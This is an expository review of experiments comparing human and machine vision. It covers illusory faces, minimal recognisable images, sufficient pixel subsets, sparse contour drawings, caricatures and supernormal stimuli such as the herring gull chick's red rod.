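The general formula that Hamilton and colleagues print leaves out one factor of $e^{-\lambda}$ per region, but their expression for four parts is correct. Its logarithm is $4\ln\lambda-16\lambda$, which has slope $4/\lambda-16$, so the probability peaks at $\lambda=0.25$, where it is about 7 in 100,000. A region then contains one part on average, counting all four kinds together. The probability falls to about 2 in 100,000 at $\lambda=0.1$, because parts are missing, and to about the same at $\lambda=0.5$, because there are too many wrong parts. At $\lambda=1$ it is about 1 in 9 million.

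These are the odds for one position in one picture, but a face could appear at many positions and sizes. The model also treats a left eye and a right eye as different kinds of part. If both count as the same kind, the peak moves to $\lambda=1/3$ and rises to about 23 in 100,000.

To test the prediction, Hamilton and colleagues made noise pictures that ranged from smooth blobs to fine static, and asked people how many faces they saw in each, from zero to nine. People reported the most faces at medium complexity (a filter width of 16). Everyone's peak was at or near this level, including that of people who saw few faces overall. The further-trained detectors, shown 5,000 noise pictures, also found the most faces at medium complexity.

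This agreement is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it may seem. The second model predicts a peak for anything that requires several parts in the right places and no clutter, so a bicycle detector might have one too. The result suggests that people and detectors both need some structure, but it may not be the same structure.

### Which parts a network uses

Gupta and Dobs trained five convolutional networks with the same architecture on different tasks, using pictures of 1,714 people and 423 categories of object. Some networks were trained to identify the person or the type of object. For others, all the faces or all the objects shared one label, so the network only had to detect that a face or an object was there. None of the networks were trained on illusory faces.

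The researchers then replaced the last part of each network with a classifier that chose between "face" and "object", and trained it on ordinary pictures of both. They covered small areas of an illusory face one at a time and measured how the answer changed. For each part of the face, they calculated the share of its pixels that supported the "face" answer.

| Original training task | Eyes | Mouth | Whole face |
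|---|---|---|---|
| Identify people and categorise objects | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Categorise objects and detect faces | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Identify people and detect objects | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Categorise objects only | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Identify people only | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Only the network trained both to identify people and to categorise objects relied on the eyes, which earlier work suggests are also the most important part for people. Three of the others relied on the mouth and the general face area, and the network trained only to identify people showed no preference for any facial part. A network's training task therefore affects which features it uses to answer "face", even when the architecture and the final question are the same.

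The network with both tasks did not match the brain recordings best, although Gupta and Dobs had also expected it to. The three networks that categorised objects matched about equally well, with peak correlations of 0.13 or 0.14, compared with 0.07 or 0.08 for the other two. There was one network per task and only 32 illusory faces, so some of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

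Covering a part shows that the network's answer depends on it, but not that its position matters. The network might respond to any dark round shape, and illusory faces contain many of them.

### Separating the arrangement from the parts

*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024) reports a case like this in monkeys. The researchers recorded from parts of the macaque brain that contain face cells, which respond more to faces than to other things. These cells also responded more to illusory faces than to matched objects. That result alone does not show that the cells detect the same arrangement that people see.

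Sharma and colleagues cut each picture into quarters and rearranged them, which keeps the parts mostly intact but destroys the arrangement. People's ratings of how easily they could see a face fell from 7.23 to 1.84 out of 10. Among people who said they never mentally put the pieces back together, the rating was 0.91, close to that for ordinary objects. But the face cells kept 37% of their preference for illusory faces in one brain area and 57% in another. When the researchers showed the quarters one at a time, those containing the "eyes" accounted for about three quarters of the original preference, even though people hardly saw a face in them.

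A matched object without a face is a useful control image, but it can't show whether a network responds to the parts of the illusory face or to their arrangement. Rearranging the parts of the original picture can help separate the two. Another option is to turn the picture upside down, as in *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia*, which keeps everything in the picture but makes the illusory face much harder to see.

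Chen and colleagues applied this reasoning to networks. They took 400 pictures from Faces in Things whose illusory faces annotators had described as non-human, and made three control images for each:

- a background crop from elsewhere in the same photograph, which keeps the scene and photographic style;
- a shuffled version of the face-like region, cut into 64 tiles, which keeps the colours and fine texture;
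- a flat patch of the region's average colour.

Each model had to choose between human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. Chen and colleagues measured *selectivity*, which is how much more often a model gives an answer when the tested property is present than when it is absent. If $p_{\text{region}}$ is the share of face-like regions that a model calls human and $p_c$ is the share for control $c$, then

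$$\Delta_c=p_{\text{region}}-p_c.$$

A positive value means that the model prefers the face-like region. Zero means that the answer is just as common without the illusory face.

### Similar rates for opposite reasons

The table shows how often each model answered "human" when the description of that category was "a human face".

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Average colour |
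|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100.0% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column. LLaVA-1.5's answers depend on the face-like region, since its selectivity is 47 points against the background and 59 against the flat patch, but Qwen2-VL has no selectivity against the background. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe 20 of the flat patches in a few words, Qwen2-VL described a person every time, while LLaVA-1.5 described a coloured wall.

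Chen and colleagues then asked Qwen2-VL the same question without a picture, and it still answered "human". Moving "human" to the end of the list of categories made no difference. When asked to describe the missing picture, the model described a person standing in a room with a white wall and a window, as it had for the flat patches. In this case, "human" seems to be the model's default answer when it has no evidence.

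But Qwen2-VL's answers did depend partly on the pictures. Across the whole collection, it answered "human" for 75% of the illusory faces that annotators thought looked human and 51% of the rest. Its selectivity could be zero because two effects cancel out. The face-like region may prompt some "human" answers, and the lack of clear content in the background may prompt others. We can't separate these effects using a single difference between two rates, so it is useful to have several controls.

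SmolVLM, another small generative model, labelled only 4.8% of face-like regions "human", but its rate on every control was close to zero, so nearly all of its "human" answers were for face-like regions. It also recognised 93% of real faces as human. The concept it learned may be narrow but properly tied to faces.

Both versions of CLIP labelled shuffled regions human far more often than intact ones. The smaller version (ViT-B/32) labelled 86% of shuffled regions human, compared with 71% of photographs of real faces. This happened mostly because of the list of categories. The text for the last category was "none of the above", which describes nothing visible, so the models matched shuffled pictures to one of the face texts, usually the human one. The edges of the tiles are not the main cause, because blurred regions, which have no such edges, gave similar rates.

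Cutting a region into 64 tiles breaks up the eyes and mouth as well as moving them. LLaVA-1.5's drop from 59% to 25% could therefore mean that it needs the parts to be arranged like a face, or that it needs intact eye-like parts in any position, as the macaque face cells mostly do. Testing it on rearranged quarters or upside-down pictures would help to tell which.

### Changing the words

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two other descriptions of the "human" category, changing the descriptions of some other categories to match. The next table gives selectivity against the background, in percentage points, for all three descriptions of "human".

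| Model | "human" | "a human face" | "a human face or human-like face pattern" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | −5.8 | +46.8 | −3.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | +0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| SmolVLM | +2.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | +8.0 | −9.5 | −6.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | +34.2 | −6.8 | +6.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 distinguished face-like regions from backgrounds with only one of the three descriptions of the "human" category. With the longest description, which includes human-like patterns in the category, it called nearly all the face-like regions human, but also 99.5% of the backgrounds. With the single word "human", it called backgrounds human more often (17%) than face-like regions (11%).

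CLIP became more selective when the researchers gave it several texts per category and described the "other" category as visible things, such as household objects without a face. Both versions then labelled face-like regions human more often than any of the three original controls, and neither labelled any flat patch human. However, the larger version failed a further control, which kept each region's mix of coarse and fine detail but scrambled where that detail appeared. It labelled 58% of these scrambled images human, compared with 36% of the intact regions.

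Wording also affects what counts as a mistake. Chen and colleagues compared CLIP's representation of "a face" with its representations of the category texts, and the closest was "a human face" in both versions. If a model treats "face" as meaning "human face", it may detect the right arrangement but choose the wrong kind of face. That error would not show that the model represents a person as present. Qwen2-VL's descriptions of a person in a room are better evidence of that, though those it gave for a flat patch have nothing to do with pareidolia.

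The first version of the study, from March 2026, attributed high rates of "human" answers to "semantic overactivation", meaning that ambiguous pictures activate the concept "human" too easily, and named LLaVA as the most extreme case. The rate on face-like objects alone cannot show what the answers depend on, so control images are needed. The controls in the November version support the March interpretation for some conditions at most. With the description "a human face", LLaVA-1.5's answers depended more on the face-like region than any other model's did. With the longest description, it answered "human" to almost everything, and it is hard to tell whether this reflects an overactive concept of a human face or an answering habit triggered by the wording.

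### Newer models

The models in these experiments are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The tested versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, and CLIP dates from 2021. Their failures on flat patches are not evidence that the leading models would fail too. There seems to be no published test of the leading models on illusory faces with comparable controls.

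The nearest evidence concerns other illusions, such as lines of equal length that look unequal. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models on 25 such illusions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In control images where one side really was 10% larger, Sonnet chose the larger side at least 99% of the time, as did Haiku with reasoning, while Haiku without reasoning did so 77% of the time. Most of the model setups could therefore detect the property being tested. The parts of the picture that produce the illusion drove the answers of Sonnet with reasoning for 16 of the 25 illusions, but those of Haiku without reasoning for only 6.

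The question also affected the answers here. Models gave more illusion answers when asked how things looked than when asked about the physical facts, and a warning not to be fooled reduced these answers. It is appropriate for the two questions to get different answers, because a person would also say that the lines look unequal but are equal. Questions about illusory faces need the same care, because "Does this look like a face?" and "Is there a person here?" have different correct answers.

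Other work suggests that some models recognise the type of picture and recall the usual answer. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, report that vision-language models overwhelmingly identify a classic illusion as present even when somebody has altered the picture to remove it. According to *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025), questions that falsely implied an illusion sharply increased the errors of GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, including on pictures that contained none. A well-known photograph of a face-like socket could cause the same problem, since a model's training data may include descriptions of the face people see in it. A new photograph, with a rearranged copy and a flat patch beside it, would make a fairer test.

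## The smallest image that is still recognised

Pareidolia tests use images of things that look like faces but aren't. Researchers can also start with a photograph of a real face, car or eagle and remove parts until people stop recognising it. A *minimal image* is a crop or set of pixels that an observer still recognises, but would not if it were reduced any further. The reduction that makes it unrecognisable must therefore remove information that mattered for recognition.

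### How the search works

Ullman, Assif and colleagues introduced the method in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (2016). The search has five steps:

1. Show people a photograph of an object and ask what it is.
2. If at least half of them name it correctly, make five reduced versions. Four are crops that each keep one corner and lose 20% of the width and height. The fifth keeps the whole view but has 20% lower resolution, which makes it blurrier.
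3. Show each version to new people, who have not seen the others.
4. Repeat from step 2 with every version that at least half of them recognise.
5. Stop when people recognise an image but none of its five reductions. That image is minimal.

Each crop keeps 64% of the previous area, so about 11% of the original picture is left after five crops. Some minimal images are about 10 by 10 pixels.

The search needs new people at each step because somebody who has just seen a whole horse may recognise its head in a few grey smudges. Two-tone images, also called Mooney images, show how much this knowledge can help. To make one, a computer blurs a photograph and then turns each pixel black or white according to its brightness. *MooneyMaker* (Reining, Matthies and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal Mooney image as unrecognisable at first but easy to interpret once the viewer has seen the original.

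Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017), in *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, used the failed reductions to work out what people need to recognise an object. They looked for features present in a minimal image but missing from its reduction, such as a piece of outline or the sharp bend where two outlines meet. They then checked whether people also failed to recognise the reduced image in other pairs when the same feature was lost. When they gave relations of this kind to a program that labels the parts of an object, its average overlap with human labels rose from 0.48 to 0.62, compared with an overlap of 0.78 between two people's labels.

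A crop removes many things at once, so this comparison alone can't show which of them caused the failure. Ben-Yosef and colleagues therefore also changed single details. In one minimal image of a horse's head, they recoloured at most four pixels to match their neighbours, which removed the dark spot of the eye. Many of these small changes made people significantly worse at recognising the object.

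### The recognition gap

The *recognition gap* is the drop in recognition between a minimal image and a failed reduction of it. There are five reductions, so the gap depends on which one you choose. Suppose 90% of people recognise the minimal image, and 45%, 40%, 35%, 30% and 20% recognise the five reductions. Ullman and colleagues used the least recognised reduction, which gives a gap of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, while the most recognised one would give 0.45.

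The average gap on the crops found by testing people was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer vision models of the time. The models were also poor at recognising the minimal images themselves. Ullman and colleagues concluded that the models lacked features and processes that human vision uses and that are "critical for recognition".

Part of the human gap comes from how the images were selected. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) report in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that the average included only minimal images with a recognition rate above 65% and reductions with a rate below 20%. The human gap therefore could not have been smaller than 0.45. The images were not selected by the models' answers, so selection did not raise the models' gap in the same way.

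A model can show a small gap on these crops even if its recognition drops sharply at another size. Two observers could both fall from 90% to 20% recognition in a single step, the first between crops 40 and 32 pixels wide and the second between crops 60 and 48 pixels wide. If we choose the crops by testing the first observer, we will use the 40-pixel and 32-pixel ones. The second observer recognises only 20% of either, so its gap is zero. To compare the two fairly, we have to find each observer's own minimal images.

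### When a network chooses the crops

In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) tested three convolutional networks on every square crop of several fixed sizes from 500 ImageNet photographs. They called a crop fragile if moving it by one pixel, or shrinking its sides by two pixels, changed whether the network classified it correctly. A classification was correct if the true category was among the network's five highest-scoring ones.

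Fragile crops were common. When crops were a fifth as wide as the picture's shorter side, nearly 8% of them could be shrunk by two pixels in at least one way that changed whether ResNet was right. For about one crop in 250, every two-pixel shrink changed the result. These crops are the closest equivalent of human minimal images, although two pixels is a much smaller change than the 20% steps in the human search.

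These changes affected people much less than they affected the networks. Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 pairs of crops to separate groups of 20 people, and the success rates for the two crops in a pair differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56 points. On six of the photographs from the original human study, the fragile crops overlapped with the human minimal images by less than 6%. The human minimal images centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head, while the network's crops contained mostly background.

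Sensitivity to an object's position does not seem to fully explain why recognition of small crops is fragile. Srivastava and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging the pooling areas in a small network. Pooling keeps only the strongest response in each area. When they then moved a tiny picture by one pixel on a black background, the network's answer changed for 10% of the shifts, down from 75%. But about 65% of crops of the same size remained fragile. Moving a crop also changes its content, because it adds new pixels along one edge and removes others from the opposite edge.

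Funke and colleagues then repeated the original search with a network instead of people. They used BagNet-33, which classifies an image from small patches and so can handle tiny crops. Starting from the whole picture, they cropped it or lowered its resolution by 20% at each step, kept the version with the highest confidence in the right category, and stopped when every reduction fell below 50%. They measured the gap as the drop in confidence from this final image to its best reduction. Using the best reduction makes the gap smaller, but it still averaged 0.99 on the original study's photographs. For a picture of glasses, the network's confidence fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. The gap was also large on ImageNet photographs.

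The average of 0.99 comes from only three photographs, because the network was not confident enough about the other six to start the search. It was confident enough about roughly 60% of the ImageNet photographs. The network's search also followed only the best crop at each step, whereas the human search followed every crop that people recognised.

The network's gap of 0.99 and the human gap of 0.71 also measure different things. The first is a drop in one network's softmax confidence, which is often close to 0 or 1, while the second is a drop in the share of people who answer correctly. If each person stops recognising the object abruptly, but at a different size from other people, that share will fall gradually.

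Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, tested their own classifier, which sorted grey 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten categories. They measured its confidence by comparing the right category's score with typical scores for the wrong categories, because softmax confidence can be high even for an uninformative patch. This confidence fell by 0.64 on average between the classifier's own minimal patches and their best reductions, but by only 0.11 for human minimal images. The human images came from only two photographs, of an aeroplane and a bird.

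The table puts these results together. A drop of 1 would mean going from certain recognition to none.

| Who was tested | Crops found by testing people | Crops found by testing a network |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.15 (Srivastava and colleagues) |
| Networks and other models | 0.14 (Ullman and colleagues); 0.11 (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum) | 0.56 (Srivastava and colleagues); 0.99 (Funke and colleagues); 0.64 (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum) |

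The drop in recognition is large for an observer's own minimal images and small for another observer's. This removes the main evidence that people are sensitive to precise details while networks are not. Funke and colleagues point out that the original argument would also imply that people lack features "critical for recognition", because their drop on the network's crops is small.

The crops themselves still differ. Most of the patches that were enough for Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's network were hard for people to recognise, and Srivastava and colleagues found little overlap in location between people's crops and networks' crops. This difference matters more than the size of the gap when comparing a learned concept with an intended one, though some of it may come from the task. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum suggest that choosing between ten categories takes less information than naming an object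 that could be anything. For example, a patch of fur may be enough to rule out aeroplanes and cars but not to identify a cat.

The same problem affects research on video. *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) describes an earlier study that identified the smallest clips from which people could recognise an action. Cropping those clips further hurt people's recognition much more than the models', while lowering their resolution in time showed no significant difference. People's recognition had determined which clips were minimal, so the cropping result may again reflect the choice of clips.

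A network's minimal images also depend on its training data. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) trained networks on photographs and on black-and-white sketches, which have no surface texture. Shuffling the positions of the networks' local features harmed recognition much more for sketches than for photographs of animals. Yet in the journal version, they estimate that even for sketches, the features a network needs span at most 4% or 5% of the image. Success on a small crop therefore does not by itself show that a network relies on texture, because the network may be using the arrangement of lines within the crop.

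### Which pixels are enough

A crop keeps neighbouring pixels together. We can also ask which individual pixels a network needs, wherever they are. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in its answer above a chosen threshold when everything else is masked. If $x_S$ is the image $x$ with only the pixels in $S$ left, and $f_c$ is the confidence in category $c$, the condition is

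$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold, for example 0.99.

Researchers find such a subset by *backward selection*. They mask each pixel in turn with the average colour of the dataset, see which one lowers the network's confidence least, and leave that one masked. They then repeat this with the remaining pixels. The pixels masked last are treated as the most important, and the subset is the smallest group of remaining pixels that still reaches the threshold. A 32-by-32 picture has 1,024 pixels, so ranking them all takes about 525,000 runs of the network. For larger pictures, a faster version uses gradients to estimate the effect of every pixel at once and masks many at a time.

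In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested how few pixels networks trained on CIFAR-10 need to recognise a picture. On average, less than 5% of the pixels (about 50) were enough for 99% confidence. When Carter and colleagues kept only 5% of the pixels in every test picture, a ResNet18 network labelled 94.8% of the pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% when it saw them in full. Its average confidence was slightly higher on the reduced pictures.

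People could rarely identify the pictures from these pixels. Four people looked at 100 pictures that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence, reduced to 5% of their pixels, and got 19.2% right. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% on full CIFAR-10 pictures. Carter and colleagues suggest that people beat chance because of colour, since blue pixels can indicate an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

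In *overinterpretation*, a network finds strong evidence for a category in pixels that mean nothing to people. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 reached 90% confidence from an average of 9% of an image. The pixels it used often lay outside the object. For example, they traced the plate and the table in an image of a pizza, and were part of the sky in an image of a traffic light.

These subsets are sufficient, but the network may not need them. The same picture can contain several separate subsets that each give the right answer, just as a person can recognise a car from either its wheels or its windscreen. The search method also affects which subset is found. For one CIFAR-10 network, the pixels gathered along the bottom border because of how the algorithm broke ties. The faster version also favoured the edges of CIFAR-10 pictures. This version was used on ImageNet, where many of the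 pixels lay near the border, so the border pattern is weak evidence that the network normally ignores the centre.

### Why meaningless pixels can work

A few scattered pixels can be useful because small pieces of evidence add up. Suppose that each of 51 pixels multiplies the odds of "bird" against the other nine categories by only 1.1. If the pixels were independent, together they would multiply the odds by $1.1^{51}\approx 129$. With ten equally common categories, the odds would go from 9 to 1 against a bird to about 14 to 1 in favour, a probability of 93%. Real pixels are not independent, so the gain would be smaller. A network can still learn to add up this kind of evidence, even when a person sees only a few coloured dots.

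To test whether the evidence is real, Carter and colleagues reduced every training picture to the selected 5% of its pixels and trained new networks on those alone. The new ResNet18 networks labelled 95.0% of the reduced test pictures correctly. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain genuine statistical patterns of the dataset.

This result probably overstates how much the pixels themselves reveal. An existing network selected them after processing the whole picture, and it favoured pixels that supported its answer, so the selection can reveal the label. If a network kept pixels on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, a new network could tell cats from dogs by position alone, even if the colours were useless. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted category instead of the true one, to avoid revealing the true category when the prediction was wrong,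 but the prediction was right about 95% of the time, so the two categories were usually the same.

Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem. New networks trained on a random 5% of each picture's pixels classified 50% to 54% of pictures correctly. So scattered pixels carry a lot of information about the category, though perhaps not enough for 95% accuracy unless the selection also contributes.

The selected pixels are also specific to the network that selected them. One ResNet18 network got 94.8% on its own pixels. On the same pixels, a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, got 25.8%, and networks of two other designs got 27.5% and 29.2%. These three had trained on the full pictures. Carter and colleagues think that the dataset contains many different patterns and that each network happens to rely on some of them. Accuracy would also transfer poorly if the selection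 had mostly picked up quirks of one network. Either way, the subset is better evidence about that network than about CIFAR-10 classifiers in general.

Masking also makes a picture unlike anything in the training set. When 95% of it is flat colour, each surviving pixel becomes an isolated dot with sharp edges that the photograph never had. Networks trained on full pictures scored only about 10% on random pixels, which is no better than guessing, although the new networks' results showed that those pixels contained enough information for 50%. A network can therefore fail on a masked picture even when the information it needs is there. If it succeeds, it still may not have used the same pixels to classify the full photograph, because it may respond differently to such a strange input.

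Some evidence indicates that overinterpretation matters for ordinary pictures. In each network, correctly labelled pictures had larger sufficient subsets than mislabelled ones. Carter and colleagues also trained networks with a random fifth of the pixels missing from every picture. ResNet18's accuracy fell by about one percentage point on normal pictures but rose from 75% to 80% on pictures with added noise, blur and other damage. Its sufficient subsets also became larger, which suggests that it relied on more of the picture.

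Feng, Wallace and colleagues used a similar method on text in *Pathologies of neural models make interpretations difficult* (2018). In *input reduction*, a researcher deletes the least important word from a sentence, checks that the model's answer is the same, and repeats until any further deletion would change the answer. If the remaining words make no sense to people, the model does not need the meaning of the full sentence to give that answer. The same cautions apply, since a sentence missing most of its words is as unusual for a language model as a masked photograph is for a classifier. Carter and colleagues note that the study did not test whether the leftover words reflected real patterns in the dataset, as their own retraining experiment tried to do for images.

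### Sparse drawings and newer models

Another way to avoid favouring either people or networks is to remove parts of an image by a fixed rule. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, turned pictures of everyday objects into outlines and broke these into fragments. They kept between 12% and 100% of the fragments, without using people's or a network's answers to choose which. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose between 12 categories, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

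People and most networks did very well on unbroken outlines. When the outlines were broken into fragments, most networks were close to guessing, but people were still right about half the time with 35% of the fragments. According to the lines Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to their results, doubling the number of fragments raised human accuracy by about 20 percentage points and network accuracy by only about 3.

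Some of the networks' failure came from the unfamiliar style of the pictures. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained a new final classifier on 120 fragmented pictures, leaving the rest of each network unchanged. This raised the fitted accuracy with all the fragments present from about 15% to 44%, compared with about 83% for people. So the networks' internal features held useful information that their original labels did not reflect, much as in the experiments with random pixels.

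GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, came close to human accuracy without any such training. The pictures were not public, so it could not have memorised them. Among the 1,038 networks given a new final classifier, accuracy correlated strongly with the number of training images (0.81) and depended little on architecture. The failures of smaller networks therefore do not reliably predict what larger ones can do. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the leading models of late 2026, or a full search for the minimal images of any vision-language model.

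A model that recognises sparse drawings accurately gives similar answers to people, but it may use different features to reach them. Lonnqvist and colleagues tested one feature, the direction of the fragments that make up an outline. They compared images made of short lines that followed the outline with control images made of dots, which marked the outline without showing its direction. People did much better with the lines, and so did the networks on average, although they were less accurate than people. The direction of the fragments therefore seems to help both.

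Two-tone images could test how a model uses prior knowledge. Reining and colleagues compared several ways of making them, some of which set the blur and brightness threshold to disrupt the object's edges. They showed 30 students the two-tone images before and after the students saw the original photographs. The methods that made objects hardest to recognise before the photographs also produced the largest improvement after them. The same test could be used on a vision-language model that accepts several pictures, but the model might just repeat the name of the object in the photograph. Showing it a photograph of a horse before a two-tone image of a car would help detect this, because a model that only repeats the name would answer "horse".

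## Caricatures and exaggerated stimuli

A caricature exaggerates whatever makes a face distinctive, whereas cropping and masking remove information from an image until recognition fails. People can often recognise a caricature easily, even when its features are more extreme than any real person's. If exaggerating a feature increases a network's response, that is evidence that the network uses the feature.

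A *caricature* is an image that exaggerates how an example differs from the average. If $x$ is a list of measurements of one face and $m$ is the same list for the average face, the caricature is

$$c = m + k(x-m),\qquad k>1.$$

Setting $k=1$ gives the original face. Values between 0 and 1 give an *anticaricature*, which is closer to the average. The table shows example calculations for an invented face, in millimetres.

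| Measurement | Average | This face | Caricature ($k=1.5$) | Anticaricature ($k=0.5$) | Enlarged 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between pupils | 62 | 60 | 59 | 61 | 90 |
| Nose length | 50 | 54 | 56 | 52 | 81 |
| Mouth width | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 |

The caricature has a longer nose and eyes that are closer together, but the same mouth, because the mouth was already average. Enlarging the picture changes every measurement but none of the proportions.

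A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one. A caricature is defined by how it is made, not by the response it draws, so an image can be a caricature without being supernormal, or the reverse.

### Recognising caricatures of people

Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, tested 20 graduate students on drawings of 18 people from their own department. A computer program represented each face by 37 lines through 169 points. It then moved every point away from an average face of the same sex to make a caricature, or towards it to make an anticaricature. Each student tried to name six caricatures ($k=1.5$), six undistorted drawings and six anticaricatures ($k=0.5$).

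Students took 3.2 seconds on average to name a caricature correctly, 6.4 seconds for an undistorted drawing and 12.3 seconds for an anticaricature. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three types. They named only about a third of the drawings, so each average time is based on about two faces per student. *Facial Distinctiveness and the Power of Caricatures* reports later experiments in which people named caricatures at least as accurately as undistorted images, and more accurately than anticaricatures.

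The students also chose the best likeness of each person from seven drawings. Their choices averaged about 16% exaggeration, although no drawing had exactly that level.

Rhodes and colleagues give two possible explanations for the faster naming. People may remember faces in an exaggerated form, so that a caricature is closer to the memory than an accurate drawing. Or the memory may be accurate, but the caricature is so unlike everyone else's face that few other people come to mind. Rhodes and colleagues preferred the first explanation, because 20 undergraduates who did not know the faces rated the undistorted drawings as the best likenesses. But these undergraduates were comparing the drawings with photographs they could see or had just seen. A caricature could be a worse likeness and still be easier to identify, so their ratings are weak evidence against the second explanation.

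Rhodes later reached a different view in *Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes* (1998), which compared caricatures and anticaricatures with "lateral" distortions, which change a face without moving it directly towards or away from the average. The results favoured a model in which people store faces without reference to an average, and caricatures work because they are distinctive.

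Other evidence suggests that the average does have a special role. After people look at a distorted face for a while, a normal face looks distorted in the opposite way. Researchers study this aftereffect with *anti-faces*, which have a negative $k$ and so lie on the far side of the average from the original face. *Adaptation aftereffects reveal how categorization training changes the encoding of face identity* describes studies in which looking at an anti-face made the corresponding face easier to recognise. The aftereffect was weaker when people looked instead at an equally different face that was not on the line through the average. Jeffery, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *Coding Facial Identity*, found that looking at the average face narrowed the range of faces that people identified as average, while alternating between two opposite extremes widened it. They conclude that one of the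 brain's channels for faces is tuned to the average.

Good recognition of caricatures does not by itself show that a network computes an average face. Most faces are near the average, so a face far from it also has few neighbours, as *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* explains. An observer that stores only individual faces will therefore also recognise distinctive faces more easily.

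### The gull chicks and the red rod

The best-known supernormal stimulus comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red patch on their parent's yellow bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks pecked even more at a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip.

In Tinbergen's earlier experiment on the colour of the patch, chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch, although people often cite the experiment as showing that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen had shown the red model more often than the others. He later decided that this had biased the result, and adjusted the figures without repeating the experiment with every model shown equally often. In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues ran both versions. The chicks preferred red when they saw all the models equally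 often, as Tinbergen had expected, but lost interest in it disproportionately when they saw it more often, and it was then not their favourite.

The finding about the rod has held up better, with some complications. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested a closely related species. The chicks were hatched in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent. One experiment with 22 chicks compared the rod, a flat card model of an adult's head, and versions of the head that each had one of the rod's features.

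| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Rod | 20.9 |

The gains from the four separate features add up to 10.95 pecks, close to the rod's actual gain of 10.5. The features seem to have contributed independently in this experiment, and the stripes contributed most. The rod is supernormal but isn't a caricature of a bill, because an adult's bill has no white stripes and exaggerating its differences from an average bill would never produce them.

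The size of the effect also depended on what else the chicks saw. In a further experiment, most of the models had at least three of the rod's features. The rod received 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, which is not a reliable difference. Ross-Smith suggests that so many attractive models made the chicks peck more in general.

Nobody has fully explained why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the parent's bill as seen from below, but in Ross-Smith's test a model of that view drew no more pecks than the ordinary side view. The chicks may be attracted to things that look like worms, or the preference may be an accident of how their nervous system works. Ross-Smith used painted knitting needles for some of the rods, and wild chicks do not come across such objects, so an accident of this kind would do little harm.

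A stronger signal does not always draw a stronger response. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested whether the begging calls of cuckoo chicks would make barn swallows bring more food, but the males brought less.

### Peak shift

Training can also make animals prefer exaggerated stimuli. If an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one colour and not for responding to a similar one, the animal may respond most to a third colour, on the far side of the rewarded one. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, find no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, although researchers usually treat the first as learned and the second as innate.

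The shift can be small. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees visited a new stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one itself, but not more often.

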